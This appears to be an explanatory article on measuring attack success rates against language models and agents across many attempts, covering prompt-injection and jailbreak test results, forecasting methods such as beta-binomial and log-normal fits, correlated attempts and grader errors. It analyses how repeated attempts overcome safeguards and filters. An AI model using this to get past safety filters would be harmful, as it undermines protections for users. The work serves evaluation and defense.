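Anthropic calls its Shade tests deliberately permissive. The attacker trains on the same scenarios it later attacks and gets many attempts at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with every try. But a real attacker may also have a better method than the test did, and in coding tests against Opus 5, a weaker attacker's 200 attempts greatly understated what a stronger one could do. When Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer, the success rate rose from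 2.68% of attempts to 90.93%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 27 out of 40 to all 40.

### When rankings change with n

The ranking of two models or two attack methods can reverse as the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* describes two attack methods whose success rates cross at 15 attempts. This can happen when one method works often on a few requests and the other works rarely but on many, which is also how a base model can overtake its trained version on pass@k.

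The computer-use results in the card for Opus 4.6 contain a similar crossing. These are the rates without additional safeguards (extended thinking means that the model reasons at length before it acts):

| Model | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, standard thinking | 19.0% | 92.9% |
| Opus 4.5, standard thinking | 35.4% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 41.8% | 92.9% |

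With standard thinking, attacks succeeded much less often against Sonnet 4.5 than against Opus 4.5 at one attempt, but slightly more often at 200. If there were 14 scenarios, attacks at 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of them against Sonnet 4.5 and 12 against Opus 4.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Even so, Sonnet 4.5's advantage of 16 percentage points at one attempt had clearly disappeared by 200. Extended thinking more than doubled the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.5 at one attempt and made no difference at 200.

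A safeguard can greatly reduce the success rate per attempt without preventing an attacker from succeeding at least once over many attempts. Against the stronger version of Shade, filters that inspect incoming text for hidden instructions reduced the rate of successful attacks on Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, but all 40 scenarios still had at least one success in 200 attempts. The filters would noticeably hinder an attacker limited to one or two tries but hardly delay one who could make 200.

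With the same filters on, Fable 5.1 had the lowest share of successful attack attempts, at 12.80%, compared with 15.76% for Sonnet 5 with thinking. However, attackers broke 36 scenarios with Fable 5.1 and 35 with Sonnet 5. The difference is again only one scenario, but it means that which model ranks as most robust depends on the measure used. Fable 5.1's result also partly reflects Opus 4.8, because filters passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to that model, and every successful attack was on a response from Opus 4.8.

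### What a single-attempt rate can support

A single-attempt success rate gives the average number of successes, but not how many scenarios they come from. At a rate of 3.1%, 1,000 attempts at similar scenarios will produce about 31 successes, even if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

Let m be the average single-attempt rate. For repeated independent attempts at each scenario, ASR@n must lie between m and 1 − (1 − m)^n. The lower limit applies if the attack always works in some scenarios and never in the others, so retrying doesn't help. The upper limit applies if all scenarios are equally difficult. At m = 4.7% and n = 100, the range is 4.7% to 99.2%, which is too wide to be useful, so finding the measured rate of 63% required a test with many attempts.

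As shown earlier, the average success rate is enough to estimate the chance of at least one success when an attacker will accept any target. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the average success rate is 0.1% and responses are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The attacker doesn't need to try anyone twice, so a defense that detects repeated attempts on the same person would not help.

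Some developers publish only a single rate. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol 97.13% for resisting instructions hidden in outside material. If this is the share of single attempts that failed, the single-attempt success rate m is 2.87%, and the success rate within 15 independent attempts at the same scenario could be between 2.9% and 35%. The score cannot be compared with Fable 5.1's 1.0% within 15 attempts, because the attacks and scenarios also differed.

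VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 gave no attack success rates by number of attempts. Later that year, it described Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 as unusual in giving separate results for coding, browsing and other settings. Anthropic has not always reported success rates both per attempt and over many attempts. In an earlier browser test, it gave the attacker 100 attempts per scenario but published only the share of encountered attacks that succeeded, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Readers could mistake this for the success rate within 100 attempts, which could have been as high as 76% if the attempts were independent.

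OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red*, a July 2026 post on automated attack testing, that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. The same month, Anthropic's card listed an attack success rate of 20% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's newer benchmark. A test that is nearly saturated at one attempt can still separate models at 15 or 100 attempts, though harder attacks would also separate them.

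When there are very many attempts, learning that at least one succeeded can also be uninformative. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and that every model failed at least once. If the attempts were divided equally, each model faced about 19,000, and a success chance of one in 6,400 per attempt would have been enough for a 95% chance of at least one failure. It is therefore unsurprising that every model failed. The number of successful attacks, which CAISI says differed sharply between models, is more useful for choosing among them.

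With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the result would still be compatible with attacks succeeding within ten attempts in up to 2.3% of situations, at the 95% confidence level. This limit covers only the attacks tested, and a stronger attacker, like the improved version of Shade in coding, could do better.

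## 2025 to 2026: predicting success at many attempts from a few

A developer who has tested a model with 100 attempts per request may need to know what would happen with 10,000. The unbiased estimator of pass@k does not work here, because it needs at least k samples per problem. Since 2025, several groups have proposed ways to forecast pass@k at larger k, but they disagree about the shape of the curve.

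### What 100 failures can rule out

Suppose 100 attempts at one problem all fail. The largest chance of success per attempt, p, that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which gives p = 2.95%. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the upper limit on p after n failures is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If p is at that limit, 1,000 attempts are almost certain to include a success, since the chance that all of them fail is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. But the 100 failures are also compatible with a p of 0.01%, which would give 1,000 attempts only a 9.5% chance of a success, or with a p of zero.

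A naive forecast for a set of problems applies the plug-in formula to each problem and averages the results. A problem with one success in 100 attempts gets p = 1% and is almost certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts, while a problem with no successes stays at zero for any number of attempts. The naive forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost the same as the share of problems already solved within 100.

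Results on the other problems in the set can improve the forecast. If many problems had one or two successes in 100 attempts, then some of the problems with no successes probably have a p only slightly below 1%.

### Fitting the distribution instead of the curve

The simplest way to use the whole set is to plot −ln c against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales, where c is the average success rate, and extend a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead calculate the curve from a fitted distribution of p. They fit it by matching the share of the distribution where p is below 1/n to the share of problems with no successes in n attempts.

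To compare the two methods, they generated artificial data with a known power-law exponent. Fitting the distribution estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line, or with the same error from 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples. These figures do not apply to the predicted success rates. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts cuts the miss rate to 25% of its starting value if the exponent is 0.30, and to 19% if it is 0.36.

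### Forecasting the most dangerous queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a model that answers many different queries once each, as it does after release. Each query has its own chance, p, of producing a particular harmful behaviour. Much of the risk that the behaviour occurs at least once often comes from the few queries with the highest p, so the researchers used small sets of queries to forecast the highest p in much larger sets.

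In most of their tests, they avoided the rule of three by calculating the probability of one specific harmful text from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling. This can reveal a p of one in a billion, but it requires access to those probabilities and leaves out every other wording of the same content.

The forecast comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums. For the queries with the highest p, the method assumes that −log p falls as a power law in the number of queries, and it fits the curve to the ten highest values. For example, suppose the top query in 100 has p = 10^−6 and the top query in 1,000 has p = 10^−4, so that −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 2.67 for 10,000 queries, or p = 0.2%, and 1.78 for 100,000, or p = 1.7%.

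Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which makes the method somewhat cautious.

They also ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimating p from 100 to 500 answers per query. The forecasts had an average error of 17 percentage points and were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 50%. All these tests assume that later queries resemble the earlier ones, which may be untrue if attackers adapt.

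### The beta-binomial fit

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated attempts at a fixed set of problems. It first explains why extending a straight line gives poor predictions. The points on the line come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are noisier than others. The fitted line can also have the wrong slope, because a power law may appear only at large k.

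For instance, suppose the average miss rate is 0.7/k + 0.1/k^0.2. It is 80% at k = 1 and 13.3% at k = 10, and a straight line through those points on a log-log plot predicts 0.37% at k = 1,000. The true value is 2.6%, seven times as high, because the second term falls much more slowly and eventually makes up most of the miss rate.

Kazdan and colleagues also found that Schaeffer and colleagues' method puts too many problems near p = 0 and therefore underestimates pass@k at large k. They replace it with a beta-binomial fit. If p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the chance of s successes in b attempts at a random problem is

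C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. The fit uses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A problem with no successes in ten attempts then counts as weaker evidence of difficulty than one with none in 1,000, and the number of attempts can differ between problems.

That flexibility lets them make more attempts at hard problems, which matter most at large k. For a simpler estimator, they prove that the best number of attempts is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 100, a problem with p = 0.5% should get about 32 times as many attempts as one with p = 5%. Nobody knows p in advance, so their method repeatedly picks the problem that looks hardest and has had the fewest attempts.

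The full method was tested on mathematics, programming and attack data, with a total budget of up to 10,000 attempts for each set of 100 to 200 problems. Its forecasts for up to 10,000 attempts per problem were the closest to the measured values. The straight-line method did worst and often predicted success rates above 100%. However, the version described in the paper fits a power law to the success rate itself. The curve that Brown and colleagues fitted cannot exceed 100%, so it might have done better.

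Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate the effect of giving hard problems extra attempts on the real data. In simulations, the extra attempts helped most when there were a few very hard problems among many easy ones.

### The anchored rule

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* presents a method called SABER, which also starts with a beta-binomial fit. Since a Beta distribution makes the miss rate fall roughly as n^(−α), the miss rates at n and N attempts differ by a factor of (n/N)^α. SABER's main version therefore starts from the measured ASR@n and needs only α from the fit:

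predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose attacks succeed on 60% of requests within 100 attempts, and α = 0.3. The predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3 = 80%, so attacks would succeed within the next 900 attempts on half of the requests where the first 100 failed. At 10,000 attempts the predicted rate is 90%.

Uncertainty about α carries over directly. If α could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts ranges from 75% to 84%. Running the formula backwards is much less reliable. Reaching 95% would take about 102,000 attempts at α = 0.3, but 18,000 at α = 0.4 and 3.3 million at α = 0.2. (The paper describes a small α as a sign of rapid growth, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

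The researchers tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests in 12 settings, which combined three kinds of attack, two models and two automated judges. With 100 attempts per request, its forecasts of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive forecast. The 1.66 figure appears in the abstract of the February 2026 revision and matches the average of the 12 individual errors, but the paper's introduction gives 1.25. A later passage gives 1.8 for SABER and 9.4 for the naive forecast with the same numbers of attempts, which is still a large advantage for SABER.

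| Setting (attack, model, judge) | Naive forecast | SABER | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini, LLM classifier | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| Text augmentation, Llama-3.1-8B, LLM classifier | 65.4% | 88.9% | 88.0% |

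The third row shows SABER's largest error, 6 percentage points. Errors in percentage points can look small when the success rate is near 100%. In one setting the forecast was 99.71% and the measured rate was 99.97%, so the predicted miss rate (0.29%) was about ten times the measured one (0.03%).

Testing more requests can help more than making more attempts at each. In a simulation with 159 requests and a true Beta distribution, 50 attempts per request gave almost as precise an estimate of α as 1,000. On the real data, reducing the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

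### Sharing information between problems

A fitted distribution also gives a forecast for a single problem with no successes. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across the set, a problem still unsolved after 100 attempts has a 90% chance of being solved in the next 900. If p follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 3, the chance is about 50%. The forecasts differ only because the results on the other problems differ.

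In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Verine and colleagues applied this approach to the programming sets CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval. They also considered a distribution with a separate group of problems at p = 0, which lets the forecast level off below 100%. They found this group especially informative where many problems had p at or near zero.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that error bars for pass@k on a whole set of questions also require a hierarchical model, one that describes both the results on each question and how questions or models vary. The paper finds no clear way to build such error bars from the central limit theorem (CLT), their usual basis.

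### A power law or an exponential?

Every forecast beyond the data depends on how common very small values of p are. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider what happens if even the safest requests keep some minimum success probability, p_min. For large n, they prove that the average miss rate is then approximately

C × n^(−ν) × (1 − p_min)^n,

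where C and ν are constants. If p_min is 0, only the power law remains. The earlier example with p uniform between 10% and 100%, where the miss rate is 0.9^n/(n + 1), has this form with ν close to 1.

A small test can easily overlook the exponential factor. With p_min = 0.1%, this factor lowers the miss rate by less than 10% at 100 attempts but divides it by about 22,000 at 10,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues report that the miss rate follows a power law when attacks are weak or absent. Under stronger attacks, the miss rate of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell faster than a power law, while that of a stronger GPT model still approximately followed one.

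*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the average miss rate ends up falling exponentially because the set of prompts is finite. As with Schaeffer and colleagues' 128 problems, the average eventually depends almost entirely on the prompt with the smallest p, whose miss rate falls exponentially. Biroli checked this with random subsets of the prompts, and the exponential fall began earlier in smaller subsets.

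Halder and colleagues' comparison does not show which explanation is right, because stronger attacks raise the smallest p in a finite set, so the change comes after fewer attempts under either explanation. A larger set of similar prompts would be a better test. If the model has a true minimum p, the change should stay near the same number of attempts as the set grows; otherwise, it should keep moving to larger numbers.

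Errors by the automated judge can also create a minimum p. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, every prompt appears to have a p of at least 1%. Biroli found this problem in the data for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where the exponential ending began after about 100 attempts under the main judge. A human check of 97 answers to the 20 hardest prompts found only two that were harmful. The main judge had flagged all 97, while a stricter judge had flagged none of them. With the stricter judge, the exponential ending did not appear within 10,000 attempts.

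### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli also disputes the power law itself, arguing that p is roughly log-normal, meaning that ln p follows a bell curve across prompts. Each time a small threshold for p is lowered tenfold, the share of prompts below it then shrinks by a larger factor than the time before, whereas under a Beta distribution the factor stays about the same.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli's fit has a median p of 1.2%. It implies that p is below 1% for 45% of prompts, below 0.1% for 7.7%, and below 0.01% for 0.3%. The share falls by a factor of about 6 between the first two thresholds and about 25 between the last two. Because very hard prompts are increasingly scarce, the average miss rate falls more steeply as the number of attempts grows, so the local exponent (the slope of the curve on logarithmic scales) keeps rising.

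The table gives the exponents Biroli measured for this model under the two judges. The last row shows what a Beta distribution would give with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values in SABER's simulation.

| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, main judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured, stricter judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Beta, α = 0.4, β = 4 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

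A Beta distribution can also produce a rising exponent, but only until n is well above β, so β would have to be in the hundreds or thousands for the rise to continue this far. The finite set of prompts does not explain the rise either, because no single prompt accounted for more than half of the remaining miss rate up to 5,000 attempts.

SABER's own results are also consistent with an exponent that rises after the first 100 attempts. Its forecasts of ASR@1000 were too low in nine of the 12 settings and too high in only two. The Beta distribution matched to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's mathematics results also predicted too little coverage at 10,000 samples.

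Jones and colleagues tested a "log-normal" baseline, which did worse than extreme value theory. That baseline assumes that −ln p is log-normal, whereas Biroli assumes that p itself is log-normal, so the result does not bear on Biroli's proposal.

### How far the forecasts differ

Comparing Biroli's log-normal fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a power law that has the same level and slope at 100 attempts shows how much the choice of curve matters.

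| Attempts | Success rate, log-normal | Success rate, power law | Power law's miss rate relative to log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% | Equal |
| 1,000 | 92.8% | 88.1% | 1.7 times |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 96.1% | 9 times |

The success rates differ by at most about five points at the values shown, but the miss rates diverge widely. The choice of distribution therefore matters most when estimating how many requests will still be safe after thousands of attempts.

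Biroli tested log-normal, Beta and power-law forecasts by fitting each to data with up to 100 variations of each prompt, then comparing it with a separate run of up to 10,000 attempts. Across two Qwen models and three ways of judging answers, the log-normal forecasts of the miss rate were off by 4% to 23% on average. The Beta forecasts were off by 25% to 94%, and those from a straight-line power law by 40% to a factor of 20. The Beta forecasts were clearly more accurate than the power law's on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the two were about equally accurate, with the power law slightly ahead under two of the three ways of judging.

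Biroli drew 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, so the log-normal fit used 30,000 answers per prompt to predict the result of 10,000 attempts. These forecasts are therefore not based on 100 attempts in the sense that SABER's are. Answers to the same variation have related outcomes, so the 30,000 answers carry less information than 30,000 independent attempts would, but still far more than 100 would.

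The log-normal method also did better on prompts left out of the fit. When Biroli fitted it to half the prompts and used the stricter labels, its average error on the other half was 5% to 16%, compared with 27% to 61% for the Beta method. On a second set of 200 prompts, the log-normal method clearly did better under the main judge, but all the methods did about equally well under the stricter labels. The experiments covered only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the long runs covered only two of those models.

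A decisive test would have to count very hard prompts. Biroli's fit implies that about 31 of 400 prompts have p below 0.1%, and that only one of those has p below 0.01%. If the share instead fell as a power law with exponent 0.49, about ten of the 31 would have p below 0.01%. A test with 100 attempts per prompt could hardly distinguish these cases, because all 100 attempts fail 90% of the time when p = 0.1% and 99% of the time when p = 0.01%. Distinguishing them would take tens of thousands of attempts at each of several hundred prompts, and a judge with a false-positive rate well below 0.01%.

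## 2026: dependent attempts and mistaken successes

All these forecasts assume that attempts at the same problem are independent and that the grader correctly identifies successes. Independence holds up well for repeated samples from one model but fails in several other common situations. A grader's mistakes can double a reported success rate.

### Three meanings of correlation

Researchers use the word "correlation" for three different things, and only one of them breaks the formula for a single problem.

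Attempts at the same problem tend to have similar results because they share its difficulty, even though they don't affect each other. Hard problems, for example, produce long runs of failures.

Attempts are truly dependent when their outcomes remain related even with the problem and its success probability p fixed. This would happen, for example, if a model performed better in some sessions than in others.

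Finally, independent attempts can produce nearly identical answers because the model gives a few answers much more often than the rest. The chance that two independent draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. In the earlier voting example, the correct answer has a probability of 30% and the leading wrong answer 40%. If 30 other answers have 1% each, two draws match about 25% of the time, as they would with four equally likely answers. The chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts is still 1 − 0.7^n.

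Bay and Yearick measured all three:

| Source of similarity | Measurement | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | Correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 | Averages over many problems |
| Dependence between attempts at one problem | Correlation of about 0.0007 | The chance of success on that problem |
| Repeated answers | 256 answers as varied as 13 equally common ones | Voting |

A correlation of 0.0007 barely changes the chance of at least one success. If p averages 1% and varies between sessions according to a Beta distribution with that correlation, 100 attempts in one session have a 62.2% chance of at least one success, compared with 63.4% for independent attempts. The measurement comes from one small model at one temperature, but the low correlation is consistent with the software drawing each answer separately.

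Shared difficulty can also make different systems seem to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. Switching models therefore doesn't guarantee independent attempts. But Eckhardt and Lee had shown that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately developed programs fail together, as *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes.

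Safeguards can also fail together. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the failures of two detectors that read the same network had a correlation of 0.646, only 0.026 higher than shared difficulty alone would predict.

### The effective sample size

Repeated attempts at the same task share its difficulty, which limits how precisely they can measure average accuracy. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike.

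Suppose a model makes n attempts at a randomly chosen problem. Let m be the mean of p across problems, and let ρ be the correlation between two attempts at the same problem. Recording a success as 1 and a failure as 0, each outcome has variance m(1 − m), and each pair of outcomes has covariance ρ × m(1 − m). The variance of their average adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, then divides by n²:

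[n × m(1 − m) + n(n − 1) × ρ × m(1 − m)] / n² = [m(1 − m)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If every attempt were at a different problem, the variance would be m(1 − m)/n. The n attempts are therefore worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

attempts at different problems. This effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. When attempts are independent given the problem, ρ is the variance of p divided by m(1 − m), the measure of spread introduced earlier.

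The table applies this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 128 MATH problems, where m = 27% and ρ = 0.48. The standard error is the typical error in estimating average accuracy on problems of this kind.

| Attempts per problem | Effective sample size per problem | Standard error | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.9 points | 27% |
| 100 | 2.06 | 2.7 points | 82.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.08 | 2.7 points | 98.44% |

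The effective sample size determines the precision of an average, but not the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. One attempt at each of 267 problems would estimate average accuracy as precisely as 10,000 attempts at each of 128. But coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, is only about 37% with two attempts per problem and almost 100% with 10,000.

The limit of 1/ρ also applies only when the benchmark is treated as a sample from a wider population of problems. If the aim is to compare models on these 128 problems only, the attempts are the only source of noise, and the standard error falls from 2.8 points with one attempt per problem to 0.28 with 100.

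Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this kind of noise in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. Pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. Independent attempts with m = 50% and ρ = 0.5 would produce similar noise, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

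### Repeating one attempt

Attempts at temperature zero are in principle copies of one attempt, and so are attempts at higher temperatures if the software reuses the random seed.

Answers at temperature zero can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that servers process requests in batches and that batch size can affect the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

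Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. Software that removes the effect of batch size reduced the number to one. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero, and found exact-match rates of 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that the effect of batch size can be irregular. For one prompt, a batch of eight changed the answer but batches of 32 and 128 did not. Such attempts should not be counted as either fully independent or exact copies.

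### Many successes from a few attacks

A large collection of successful attacks may contain few distinct ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools on 560 practice tasks. Against a small Qwen model, one tool found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. Under the most effective of these, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy on 11.

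He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repetition. The tools kept rewording a few attacks, so the model learned little from the additional ones they found. By the researchers' measure, both collections soon stopped covering new kinds of attack.

The evidence for a weaker defence is limited. If the two results were independent, a gap of eight tasks or more would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but apart from the eight-task gap, the differences were only one or two tasks. Two of these three smaller differences came from comparisons using a Llama model, for which the collections were nearly the same size.

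Counting duplicates as independent attempts overstates the chance of success. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, all rewordings of five methods, and each method has an independent 10% chance of working on a given target. If wording makes no difference, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^5 = 41%. Treating all 100 attempts as independent would give almost 100%.

### Learning from failures

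A person who learns from failures has a rising chance of success. The formula can handle this with one change. Let h_k be the chance that attempt k succeeds if all earlier attempts have failed. The chance of at least one success is then exactly

1 − ∏(1 − h_k),

whatever the dependence between attempts. If h_k starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, ten attempts have a 43.5% chance of at least one success. With h_k fixed at 1%, they have only a 9.6% chance.

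In real data, the average success rate may still fall from one attempt to the next, because a growing share of the remaining targets are hard.

Measuring how much learning helps an attacker requires a comparison with an attacker who makes the same number of attempts without learning. The figures in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) include no such comparison. Fixed attacks succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of attempts against agents trained with He and colleagues' improved method. Attackers who revised their attacks over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen as weak spots. But even without learning, an attacker who makes 250 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 22% of the time.

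### A filter that blocks every attempt

A shared filter can make all attempts fail together. Suppose that for each request there is a 50% chance that a filter blocks every attempt. If it doesn't, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 10%. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

0.5 × (1 − 0.9^n),

which never exceeds 50%. If the filter instead made a fresh decision on every attempt, each attempt would have an independent 5% chance of success.

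| Attempts | One decision for all attempts | A fresh decision each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 32.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | just under 50% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | almost 100% |

Single-attempt tests cannot distinguish the two filters. The bounds that don't assume independence still hold, but for 100 attempts they allow the chance of at least one success to be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

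With one decision for all attempts, the correlation between any two attempts is only 0.053, so even a small correlation can put a fixed limit below 100% on the chance of at least one success. It doesn't always do so. Suppose there is no filter and p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution with α = 0.9 and β = 17.1. The mean success rate is still 5% and the correlation is still 0.053, so 100 attempts have the same effective sample size, 16.1. But the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 82%, and it keeps rising towards 100% with more attempts.

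Safety engineers use the same arithmetic for backup systems. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), the chance that two barriers both fail is approximately

q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q_1 × q_2,

where q_cc is the chance that a common cause disables both, and q_1 and q_2 are their separate failure rates. If each barrier fails 1% of the time by itself, both fail together 0.01% of the time. A common cause with a probability of 0.5% raises this to 0.51%, about 50 times as high.

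A shared cause can also be a fault in the test, such as the failed file download in the cybersecurity puzzle. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) says that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

### Mistaken successes

Even when attempts are independent, the result depends on what counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* collected 100 answers from Llama 2-7B to each of 50 harmful requests, at temperature 0.8 and with the wording unchanged, then judged the answers in several ways.

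| Way of judging | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| The answer contains no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| A trained classifier | 80% |
| A language model following stricter scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal review by a person | about 42% |

The refusal-phrase check accepts anything that doesn't look like a refusal, including incoherent text. Because false positives accumulate over many attempts, a modest error rate is enough to explain the 100%. If the human review is right, 29 of the 50 requests had no real success. A check with an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each answer would have had an 84% chance of counting all 29 as successes.

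None of these figures is a definitive success rate, because the automated methods differ in accuracy and in what they measure, and the human review had no formal criteria. But all three automated methods found no successes when there was only one answer per request, so the 50% and 42% figures suggest that repetition exposed some real failures of the safeguards.

The choice of grader can also reverse a ranking. Of the eight attack methods in the main benchmark, one came first under the refusal-phrase check, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under the stricter grader, with 2.7%. Many of the answers this method produced merely restated the request.

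Stricter automated graders make mistakes too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers to harmful requests. Four automated graders did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. The test was unusually hard because another automated grader had already flagged every answer in the collection as harmful, so obvious refusals were missing.

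Schwinn and colleagues corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also judged harmful. In one comparison, an attack based on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer has a 20% chance of being a real success, and the grader's mistakes are independent, five flagged answers have a 67% chance of including at least one real success.

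That independence is doubtful for graders. Schwinn and colleagues' graders were consistently wrong on some kinds of request, even though they agreed almost unanimously. Having people check a sample of the flagged answers is safer than relying on agreement between graders.

If the error rates are known, a simple equation can correct an average success rate per attempt. Let t be the chance that the grader recognises a real success and f the chance that it accepts a failure. The true rate is

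(reported rate − f) / (t − f).

With t = 90% and f = 1%, a reported rate of 1.445% corresponds to a true rate of 0.5%. If f were 1.2%, the same reported rate would correspond to a true rate of only 0.28%. When successes are rare, a small uncertainty about the grader can therefore change the estimated true rate substantially.

### When all attempts should succeed

Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is the better measure when people need reliable behaviour, but it would understate the risk from an attacker who needs only one success.

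The choice between requiring one success and requiring all of them also matters when a grader judges the same answer repeatedly, although the repeated judgements give the model no new chance to succeed. Suppose a grader calls a borderline answer harmful 20% of the time and judges it ten times. The answer counts as harmful 89% of the time if one harmful verdict is enough, but almost never if all ten must be harmful.

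Monteuuis and colleagues tested this stricter rule on several attacks and open models. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the grader's temperature to zero, so randomness in the grader had caused it.

Requiring all ten verdicts to agree removes random mistakes but not consistent ones, since a grader that always misreads an answer will misread it all ten times. It also discards real successes, because a grader that recognises a real success 95% of the time will recognise it ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Averaging the verdicts and checking the result against human labels avoids choosing between these two extremes.

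### What to report

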